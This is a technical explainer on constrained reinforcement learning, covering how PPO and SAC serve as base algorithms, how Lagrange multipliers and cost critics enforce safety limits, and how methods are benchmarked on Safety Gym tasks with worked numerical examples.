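# PPO and SAC as base algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning

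## The constrained learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) are two standard algorithms for this, especially common in robotics and other continuous control tasks. Both are designed to maximise reward, to which SAC adds a bonus for randomness, and neither has a built-in safety limit. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit by requiring the agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm, such as the number of collisions, under a set level. PPO or SAC then serves as the base algorithm, to which a designer adds the constraint.

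### Policies, returns and critics

A small wheeled robot has to drive to a marked spot on the floor. At every time step it reads its sensors (the state), sets its motors (the action) and receives a number (the reward), perhaps for moving closer to the spot. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In PPO and SAC the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, so the robot may act differently on two visits to the same state.

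What the agent maximises is the total of the rewards that follow, the return. Usually this is a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Chance enters through both the policy and the environment, so algorithms work with the expected return R(π), the average over many runs of the same policy.

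The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a. A network called the critic learns to predict these values. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). A positive advantage means action a is better than the policy's average in that state, so training makes that action more likely.

### Adding a cost and a limit

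When patches of dangerous ground lie between the robot and its goal, the usual formal description is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, which records unsafe events separately from reward. Everything on the reward side then has a counterpart on the cost side, as *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) sets out: a cost return, a cost critic that predicts it, and a cost advantage. An action with a positive cost advantage is more dangerous than the policy's average, so training should make it rarer, whereas it should make an action with a positive reward advantage more common.

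With C(π) for the expected total cost and d for the cost limit, the problem reads:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

There may be several costs, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it keeps every cost within its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Once a cost is within its limit, reducing it further has no value in itself. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) defends this formulation on the ground that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer.

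A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at each unsafe step and train unmodified PPO or SAC on the result. Ray and colleagues object that a designer who knows the required level of safety cannot compute, before training, which penalty will produce it. A penalty that is too small yields an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. They also object that even if a penalty leads to safe behaviour by the end of training, the agent may behave unsafely during it.

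Later experiments bear out the complaint about tuning. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, ten times per weight. They had rescaled the learning signals so that a weight of 1 balanced reward and cost equally in every task. The weight that met a given limit still differed from task to task. Even after the sweep, the weight they picked for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75 on a circling task and 28.05 on a box-pushing task. (They attribute some misses of this kind to smoothing in their estimates.)

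Penalties also weaken accountability. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out that lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is visible to everyone. They accept penalties when the quantity is a soft preference and no particular level matters.

Constrained reinforcement learning still requires someone to write the cost function, and an error there produces an unsafe agent just as an error in the reward would. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, but reply that agents can learn costs from human data, as they can learn rewards, and that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" transfers between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

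### The multiplier as a price

The standard way to turn the constrained problem back into something PPO or SAC can handle is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Suppose we minimise L over λ for each policy π. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy is within the limit, the minimum is R(π), reached at λ = 0. Maximising this minimum over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the original problem. With λ fixed, a base algorithm can solve the problem as an ordinary one whose reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost.

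A small example shows both the use of the multiplier and its weakness. There is one state and one decision. Action A gives reward 1 and cost 1, action B gives neither, and the cost limit is 0.5. A policy is the probability p of choosing A. Its expected return and expected cost both equal p, so it is feasible when p ≤ 0.5, and the best feasible policy chooses A half the time.

| λ | Reward minus λ × cost for A | The same for B | What maximises the Lagrangian | Expected cost |
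|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | always A | 1, over the limit |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | any mixture of A and B | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | always B | 0, with the allowance unused |

At λ = 0.5 the penalty is too small and the learner incurs as much cost as it can, while at λ = 2 the penalty is so large that it incurs none. The correct multiplier is 1. If the limit rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the best achievable return would also rise from 0.5 to 0.6, one unit of return per unit of permitted cost. In general, the multiplier at the solution measures how sensitive the best objective value is to the level of the constraint, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains.

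Since the right value of the multiplier λ is unknown in advance, most methods adjust it during training. After each batch of experience, they set λ to λ + η(C(π) − d), or to zero if that is negative, where η is a small step size. This raises λ while C(π) is above the limit d and lowers it while C(π) is below. Methods that alternate between updating λ and updating the policy are called primal-dual methods.

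But the optimal λ does not determine the optimal policy. At λ = 1 every mixture in the example has the same Lagrangian value, 0.5, including the policy that always chooses A and breaks the limit by a factor of two. A learner at λ = 1 therefore has no reason to prefer the feasible mixtures. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the problem also arises outside toy cases. In their example an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place, and no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that it learns to do so. They conclude that primal-dual methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy. These methods instead produce a sequence of policies that meets the requirement on average over time. In the two-action case, the learner would alternate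 between all A and all B as λ crosses 1, with an average cost of 0.5 but no single policy along the way that is both feasible and optimal.

With randomised policies, the right answer is at least among the candidates that tie for the best penalised score. In other problems, a fixed penalty weight can miss it altogether. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. A weight below 1 drives x to π/2, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 drives it to 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At exactly 1, those two extremes tie, and the true solution between them scores worse than either.

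### Benchmark tasks and their measures

Most of the experimental evidence about constrained PPO and SAC comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues released the first, Safety Gym, in 2019. It has three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. It should avoid hazards (circles on the ground that it can enter but should not), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Eighteen of the environments have constraints, and the dangers are denser in half of these than in the other half.

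The cost is 1 for every time step with an unsafe interaction of any kind and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the usual limit is 25, so a robot that meets the limit spends on average at most 2.5 per cent of its time in unsafe contact. The limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same 25 unsafe steps, spread evenly over the episode, would add up to only about 2.5, so interpreting a limit requires knowing whether the costs are discounted.

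*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite. It added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and more tasks, including velocity tasks that reward a simulated body for running fast but constrain its speed. It kept the cost limit of 25. Unconstrained PPO exceeds this limit in all the single-agent results, but by very different margins. Its average episode cost is about 48 for Point on the easier goal task, about 399 for Car on the easier button task, and about 933 for the running "half-cheetah".

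The limit of 25 is therefore a convention, and how strict it is depends on the task. Spoor and colleagues plotted the best return against the cost for each of their eight tasks. The slope of each curve shows how much return is gained per unit of extra cost allowed. On the circling task, the return falls steeply once the cost drops below about 20 and hardly changes above that, so the usual limit is lenient there. They recommend testing at two or three limits per task, for example 15 and 40 for Point on the goal task. A stricter limit can change how well a method appears to perform. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit to zero and reports that Lagrangian methods then failed to reach a reasonable reward because their training was unstable, although it was comparing them with its own method.

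Ray and colleagues proposed three measures, which later work has largely adopted. The first two are the average return and average cost per episode, which describe the finished policy when measured at the end of training. The third, the cost rate, is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. An agent that finishes training above the cost limit ranks below every agent that finishes within it. If two agents finish within the limit after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

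### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Final cost and cost rate measure different things. Suppose one run's episodes cost 50 each for the first half of training and nothing afterwards, while another's cost 25 throughout. Both runs have a cost rate of 0.025, exactly what the usual limit allows. The first run produces the safer policy but spends half of training at double the limit. Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate doesn't distinguish a steady run from a wildly oscillating one, and that a very long run can average away a bad start.

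Which measure matters depends on where training takes place. In a simulator, unsafe steps harm no one, so only the finished policy matters, but on a physical machine each unsafe step can cause real harm. Point and Car trained for ten million steps in the 2019 experiments, so a run with a cost rate of 0.025 contains 250,000 steps of unsafe contact and still counts as satisfactory. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) argue that a safe learner must avoid hazards throughout exploration, and they observe that the intermediate policies of ordinary Lagrangian training often break the limit. The complaint about timing therefore applies to an adaptive penalty too, and writing the requirement as a constraint answers it only if the algorithm also satisfies the constraint while it learns.

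PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data its current policy has just gathered. SAC is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Ray and colleagues argue that without a replay buffer, model-free algorithms (those that learn no model of their environment) must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. This would favour SAC where training itself is dangerous, but their experiments did not include SAC.

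### Where the constraint can act

Researchers have proposed five places to apply the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian puts it in an adaptive penalty and changes little else in PPO. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) builds it into the policy update, so that each learning step must satisfy an estimate of the limit. SAC-Lagrangian uses reward and cost critics that learn from stored data. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), it needs less experience than PPO-Lagrangian but is less stable and suffers from biased value estimates. Other methods, such as *Saute RL* (2022), keep the algorithm and change the environment by adding safety information to the state that the agent observes. Finally, an action filter replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out.

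## How PPO and SAC update a policy

PPO and SAC are both actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy network (the actor) together with a critic. PPO uses the critic to evaluate actions the agent has already taken, then makes the better ones more likely. SAC uses the critic's gradient to move the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, including actions the agent has never tried. A constraint is therefore added at a different point in each algorithm, and critic errors affect the policy more directly in SAC.

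### From a batch of experience to advantages

In each iteration of PPO, as described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), N copies of the agent run the current policy in parallel for T time steps each, which yields a batch of NT transitions. PPO estimates the advantage of each action in the batch, trains on the batch for a few passes, then discards it and collects another.

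The advantage estimate starts from the critic's one-step error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 from the current state, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 12 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88, so the action turned out better than the critic predicted.

On its own, this error is an estimate of the advantage with little noise, but it is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. The alternative is to add up the discounted rewards that actually followed and subtract V(sₜ). That estimate is right on average however poor the critic, but it is noisy because it includes the luck of every later action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the two. They take the estimates that use one step of real reward, two steps,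 three steps and so on, and average them with weights that shrink by a factor g each time. The average simplifies to

Âₜ = δₜ + (γg)δₜ₊₁ + (γg)²δₜ₊₂ + …

(The usual symbol for g is λ, but g is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.) At g = 0, only the one-step error remains. At g = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(sₜ).

The same formula works for costs, where g affects how much a later cost counts against earlier actions. Suppose a robot turns towards a hazard and touches it once, 20 steps later, at a cost of 1, while an untrained cost critic predicts zero everywhere. With γ = 0.99, the turn's estimated cost advantage is 0 at g = 0, about 0.29 at g = 0.95 and about 0.82 at g = 1.

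The discount factor γ also trades bias against noise, but lowering it biases the estimate even if the critic is perfect, whereas lowering g does so only if the critic is inaccurate. In the 2015 experiments, the best g was much lower than the best γ. In PPO, the sum stops at the end of the T-step segment, and the critic's prediction for the last state is used to estimate the rewards after it.

### The clipped objective

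An ordinary policy-gradient method takes one gradient step per batch, because the gradient is correct only for the policy that collected the data. Further steps on the same batch would save experience, but Schulman and colleagues found in 2017 that they often led to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), prevents this by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. This is the average of log(π_old(a|s) / π_new(a|s)) over actions from the old policy, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. TRPO needs costly second-order calculations to enforce the limit. PPO uses ordinary gradient steps and works with the probability ratio

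ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

which starts at 1 and reaches 1.5 when the action has become 50 per cent more likely. For each action in the batch, PPO maximises

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. With the usual ε = 0.2 the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage Â | Ratio ρ | ρÂ | Clipped ratio × Â | Objective (the smaller) | Effect of this action on the update |
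|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | makes the action more likely |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | makes the action more likely |
| −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | makes the action rarer |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | makes the action rarer |

With an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 1.5, the objective stays at 2.4 even if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a bad action once it is more than 20 per cent less likely than before. But if the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely, the minimum in the formula keeps the full gradient so that the update can correct the change. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried the clip without the minimum and found that it performed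 extremely badly.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that PPO's clip is equivalent to a KL penalty with a separate weight for each sample. The weight is zero for samples that keep their gradient, and for the others it is exactly the value that cancels the advantage. The clipped and penalty versions produced indistinguishable training curves on five simulated tasks. The clip therefore acts as a penalty that switches on abruptly at the edge of the clipping range, where it cancels the gradient that would move the policy further out but adds none to bring it back.

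PPO makes several passes over the batch in small random portions (minibatches). The loss also includes the critic's squared prediction error if the policy and critic share weights, and sometimes a small bonus for randomness. As a second safeguard, modern implementations often measure the KL divergence on each minibatch and end the passes early if it exceeds a threshold, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes.

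"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) compared PPO's clipped objective with alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result on the task.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
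| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |

The score without any safeguard is negative because of one task, half-cheetah, in which training left the policy far worse than random. With the adaptive penalty, the weight doubled whenever the measured KL divergence exceeded 1.5 times a target and halved whenever the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. PPO's first paper already included an adaptive penalty weight, but it applied to the size of the policy change rather than to cost.

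These results explain why the clip became standard, but the margin of 0.08 over the adaptive penalty comes from 21 runs per setting, without error bars. Later researchers disputed how much the clip contributes. Colletti and Holzinger cite work by Engstrom and colleagues that attributes most of PPO's gain over TRPO to implementation details, such as how the code scales rewards. Wang and colleagues kept the implementation fixed and varied the clip, and training failed on every task with ε = 0.6 or no clip. These findings are compatible because PPO also fails when it has the clip but lacks the other details.

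### Why ratios still leave the range

An action's ratio can still change after its gradient is removed. All states share one policy network, so gradients from other samples can push a ratio that is already out of range further out. Momentum, which carries earlier steps' direction into the current update, can do the same. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found such an outward push in 25 to 45 per cent of them, depending on the task. At the end of an update, over 30 per cent of the ratios were outside the range on three of their simulated tasks (Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d). The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, although the nominal ceiling was 1.2.

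Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, blame the missing pull back. Their replacement objective, SPO, is

ρÂ − (|Â| / 2ε)(ρ − 1)².

For a positive advantage, SPO's objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε, and for a negative one at 1 − ε. With Â = 2 and ε = 0.2, the objective equals 2.2 at a ratio of 1.2 but only 1.75 at 1.5, so gradient ascent brings the ratio back down. An experiment tested this by comparing PPO and SPO on six simulated tasks, with policy networks of three and seven layers. The metric was the largest average distance of the ratios from 1 in any batch during training.

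With three layers, PPO's largest ratio deviation was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but over 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it was over 100 on all six. SPO's stayed below 0.2 throughout. On three of the four tasks where three-layer PPO kept the deviation small, it also earned a higher return than SPO, for example 4,550 against 3,602. With seven layers, SPO had the higher return on every task, so the case for it is much stronger for deep networks. The experiment supports the claim that the clip fails to bound the ratio, but a tighter bound doesn't always lead to a higher return.

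Even if every ratio in the batch stayed in range, the KL divergence between the old and new policies could still be arbitrarily large, as Wang and colleagues prove. This is because PPO computes the ratio only for the action the agent took. If the ratio were at least 0.8 for every possible action in a state, the divergence there could not exceed −log 0.8, about 0.22, by a result in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). Suppose instead that the old policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent chose 1. A new policy with mean 0.763 and standard deviation 0.1 gives that command the same probability density. The ratio is 1 and the clip does nothing, yet the KL divergence is about 76. In the 2017 paper, the first PPO update on Hopper had a divergence of about 0.02.

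With discrete actions, the ratio can understate or overstate how much probability has moved. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of each. When an action's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, which is inside the range, although 19 per cent of the probability has moved to other actions. When an action's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside the range, although hardly any probability has moved. They concede that the approximation may be good enough in classical tasks with few actions. Xie and colleagues likewise call the unbounded case extreme because it concerns a single data point, whereas the average distance of the ratios from 1 over a large batch does measure how far the policy has moved.

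*PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) points out that PPO lacks the guarantee of steady improvement that the theory behind TRPO provides. A constrained version of PPO has the same problem with costs. The cost advantages in a batch describe the policy that collected it, so they become a poor guide to the new policy's costs if the policy changes a lot during the update.

### How SAC learns from stored transitions

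After each step, SAC adds the state, action, reward, next state and an end-of-episode flag to its replay buffer, and it trains on small random samples from the whole buffer. Old transitions stay useful as the policy changes because the environment's response to an action does not depend on the policy that chose the action. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) reports that a small four-legged robot learned to walk using the paper's version of SAC and 160,000 steps of real experience, or about two hours.

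SAC maximises the return plus a bonus at every step equal to the policy's entropy times a temperature α. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. For a given critic, the ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). An action whose Q-value is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely at α = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.1. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving α, so a temperature that suits one reward scale is wrong for another.

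Each round of training updates the critics, the actor and the temperature. For the critics, SAC takes a stored transition and samples a new action a′ from the current policy in the next state s′. It then computes the soft Bellman target:

y = r + γ[min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)].

Each of the two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, takes a gradient step that reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the target y. If the episode ended at this transition, y is r. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2, the two predictions for the next state are 10 and 12, and log π(a′|s′) is −0.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × (10 + 0.1), or about 11.

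The bars in the formula mark target networks, which are copies of the critics that lag behind them. After each update, SAC moves the copies' weights a small fraction of the way towards the critics' current weights. Without the copies, every change to a critic would immediately change the target it is learning to match. Some versions of SAC, including one in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), instead copy the critics' weights at fixed intervals.

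The actor update needs actions that vary smoothly with the policy's parameters. The policy network therefore outputs, for example, a mean m and a spread σ, and SAC forms the action as m + σz, where z is random noise (it then squeezes the result into the allowed range). The loss to minimise is

α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)).

SAC's gradient passes from the critic through the action to m and σ, a technique called reparameterisation. If the predicted return rises as a motor command increases, the update raises m. PPO never takes the gradient of its critic with respect to the action, and updates its policy only by reweighting actions that the agent tried and whose consequences are in the batch.

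SAC learns more from each transition than PPO does, but its actor shifts towards any action whose value the critic overestimates, and the replay buffer may contain no data that would correct the error. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn even a humanoid task with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but that using two made training significantly faster.

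### The temperature as a Lagrange multiplier

The first version of SAC left α for the user to choose, and a poor choice could ruin performance. In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues instead made α the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy constraint in a constrained problem, which maximises the expected return subject to an average entropy of at least H̄ at each time step. They solve this problem backwards from the final step. At that step, the return is linear in the policy and the set of policies with enough entropy is convex, so the Lagrangian form has the same solution as the constrained problem.

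The temperature update, with step size η and with H(π) for the policy's average entropy, is

α ← α − η(H(π) − H̄).

SAC raises α when the policy's entropy H(π) is below the target H̄ and lowers it when the entropy is above the target. If we treat the shortfall, H̄ − H(π), as a cost with a limit of zero, this is the same rule as the multiplier update for a cost limit, λ ← λ + η(C(π) − d). SAC with automatic temperature is therefore a primal-dual method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also connects this multiplier with the one on safety constraints. In code, SAC usually adjusts log α, which keeps α positive.

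The usual entropy target H̄ is minus the number of action dimensions. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because a probability density can exceed 1. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, entropy is highest when every value is equally likely, at log 2, or about 0.69. The target for this command is −1, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37.

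The method is known to converge for convex problems. The problem is not convex with neural networks, but Haarnoja and colleagues report that the method works in practice and largely removes the need to tune α by hand. This success doesn't automatically carry over to safety constraints. SAC can calculate its policy's entropy in any state directly from the network, whereas a policy's cost depends on the environment and builds up over an entire episode. The standard update also averages entropy over the states in the replay buffer. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this enforces a local constraint on stored states rather than on whole trajectories, where a cost limit normally applies.

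Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, argues that the update does not treat the entropy requirement as a true inequality. H̄ should be a lower bound, with the policy free to be more random. But α keeps falling as long as entropy is above H̄, so in his simulations ordinary SAC settled almost exactly at the bound. He adds a slack variable Δ(s), a learned non-negative amount that is added to the target in each state.

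He tested it on six simulated tasks with 24 runs each, and replaced 5 or 20 per cent of the trained policies' actions with random ones. The modified SAC kept its entropy above the bound on average and was more robust to the random actions than ordinary SAC, but without them it sometimes received less reward.

Whether settling at the minimum entropy is a flaw depends on the goal. The problem Haarnoja and colleagues formulated doesn't reward entropy above the minimum. They expected the constraint to be tight in most cases, because the best policy for reward alone is normally deterministic. When it is tight, settling at the bound is the correct solution. Kobayashi's complaint applies if the designer wants extra randomness for robustness. Cost limits work the same way, so the learner tends to incur as much cost as the limit allows.

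Two other criticisms concern the critic's target. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) derives the target from the constrained problem and finds that the usual formula omits a term, −αH̄ per future step. According to the paper, this omission can cause too much or too little exploration. The evidence is a single run on a pendulum, with an unusual positive entropy target. In a task that never ends and at a fixed α, the missing term would shift all Q-values equally and leave the policy unchanged. It could matter if some actions end the episode sooner, because the term would be added fewer times for those actions.

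The other criticism is more relevant to constraints. Since α appears in the target y, each change in α also changes the values that the critics are trained to predict. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one critic on reward and another on future entropy, neither of which contains α. α is used only when the actor combines the two predictions. The entropy critic also makes it possible to constrain the total entropy of a trajectory, much as a cost critic makes it possible to constrain total cost.

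Adding this to an advanced variant of SAC raised the return on a simulated humanoid from 10,829 to 12,542. However, some of the gain may come from tuning, because the entropy budget was set differently for the humanoid and one other task than for the other six. The argument about moving targets applies equally to a critic trained on reward minus λ times cost, because its target changes whenever λ does.

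### Where a constraint can enter

In both algorithms, a designer can change the learning signal, the policy's loss or the way the algorithm uses its data.

| Algorithm | Place | What a constraint can do there |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Advantage | Subtract λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, after which a single clip acts on the mixture |
| PPO | Loss | Add a penalty if the ratios and cost advantages predict that the new policy will exceed the limit |
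| PPO | Batch statistics | Use the average episode cost of the fresh batch as an estimate of C(π) and update λ from it |
| SAC | Critics | Train a cost critic with its own Bellman target, beside the reward critics |
| SAC | Actor loss | Add λ times the predicted cost of the action, so that α and λ both compete with the same reward term |
| SAC | Replay buffer | Store the cost of each transition and, if useful, replay unsafe transitions more often |

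The PPO batch comes from the current policy, so its average cost is a direct but noisy measurement of whether that policy meets the limit. SAC's replay buffer mixes data from many earlier policies, so its average cost may be far from the current policy's. To update λ, SAC therefore needs either recent complete episodes or a cost critic accurate enough to replace them.

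## The case for PPO with an adaptive penalty

PPO already collects the data an adaptive penalty needs, because the algorithm can raise or lower the penalty weight λ after each batch according to the batch's average episode cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds a second critic and two lines of arithmetic to PPO and leaves the clipped update unchanged. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, an open-source library of constrained algorithms, calls the method "just a minor change" to TRPO and PPO. The current OmniSafe documentation adds that it works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm and turns an unsafe one into a safe one.

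The last claim is too strong, since the method limits only average cost and may exceed the limit during training. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that PPO with a learned cost penalty usually ends up near the limit, and that the added complexity of more elaborate methods needs to be justified.

### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

The designer chooses the cost limit d, a starting value for λ and a learning rate η for the multiplier. Each iteration then runs as follows.

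1. Run the current policy to fill a batch, and store the cost of every step beside its reward. Average the total undiscounted cost of the completed episodes to get the measured cost Ĉ.
2. Compute each action's reward advantage A_r from the reward critic. Compute its cost advantage A_c by the same formula from the cost critic, a second value network.
3. Combine the two: A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).
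4. Make several passes over the batch with PPO's clipped objective, using A as the advantage.
5. Train the reward critic on the rewards and the cost critic on the costs.
6. Set λ to λ + η(Ĉ − d), or to zero if that is negative. Then discard the batch.

Implementations differ on when to update λ. OmniSafe updates it after all the policy updates. In *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for Ji and colleagues' SafePO library, the example code updates λ before combining the advantages, so a batch that reveals a violation is already subject to the higher penalty.

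Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, perhaps because it takes a shortcut across a hazard. Whether PPO makes the action more likely depends on the penalty coefficient λ.

| λ | A_r − λA_c | After division by 1 + λ | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | more likely |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | more likely |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | rarer |
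| 9 | −17 | −1.7 | rarer |

With the same data, the update makes the action more likely at λ = 0.25 and less likely at λ = 1. The direction reverses at λ = 0.5, the ratio of the action's reward advantage to its cost advantage. Every action that is better than average on reward but worse on cost has its own threshold, so as λ rises, PPO first discourages the actions with the smallest reward advantage relative to their cost advantage.

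### Dividing by 1 + λ

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), add up to one. This keeps the combined advantage from growing in proportion to λ, without changing which actions PPO favours. Otherwise, a high λ would make the policy gradient much larger, and the advantage term would outweigh any entropy bonus in the loss. The FSRL library also has a rescaling option for its Lagrangian methods, switched on by default.

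Dividing by 1 + λ may have no effect, depending on when the code normalises advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. If this happens after reward and cost are mixed, it removes any positive factor common to all the advantages, so the division by 1 + λ cancels exactly. λ is then still the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost.

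Normalising the reward and cost advantages separately before combining them changes what λ means. Suppose the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 5 and the cost advantages 0.5. After separate normalisation, λ = 1 gives the two equal influence, which corresponds to a multiplier of 10 on the original scale. This makes it easier to use one learning rate for λ across tasks with different units. The drawback is that when the policy is nearly safe, the cost advantages may vary very little. If their standard deviation falls to 0.01, the same λ = 1 corresponds to a multiplier of 500, and small errors in the cost critic can start to drive the policy updates.

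Spoor and colleagues balance the gradients instead. They weight the reward gradient by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost gradient by λ/(1 + λ), then multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. This rescaling is why λ = 1 balanced reward and cost in their sweep.

### How far λ moves in one update

SafePO's example starts with λ = 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035, a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 50. A plain gradient step gives

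λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

For the short cut in the table, this is enough to change the combined advantage from nearly 1 to about −0.4. A single batch at twice the limit would make the policy update lower the probability of that action instead of raising it.

SafePO instead uses Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. These two quantities have the same size on the first update, so λ changes by the learning rate, 0.035, whatever the size of the gradient. λ rises from 0.001 to 0.036. The short cut's combined advantage is still about 0.9, so PPO still encourages it. If the measured cost stayed at 50, λ would need 15 updates to pass 0.5. That is 300,000 environment steps with batches of 20,000, the size Spoor and colleagues used.

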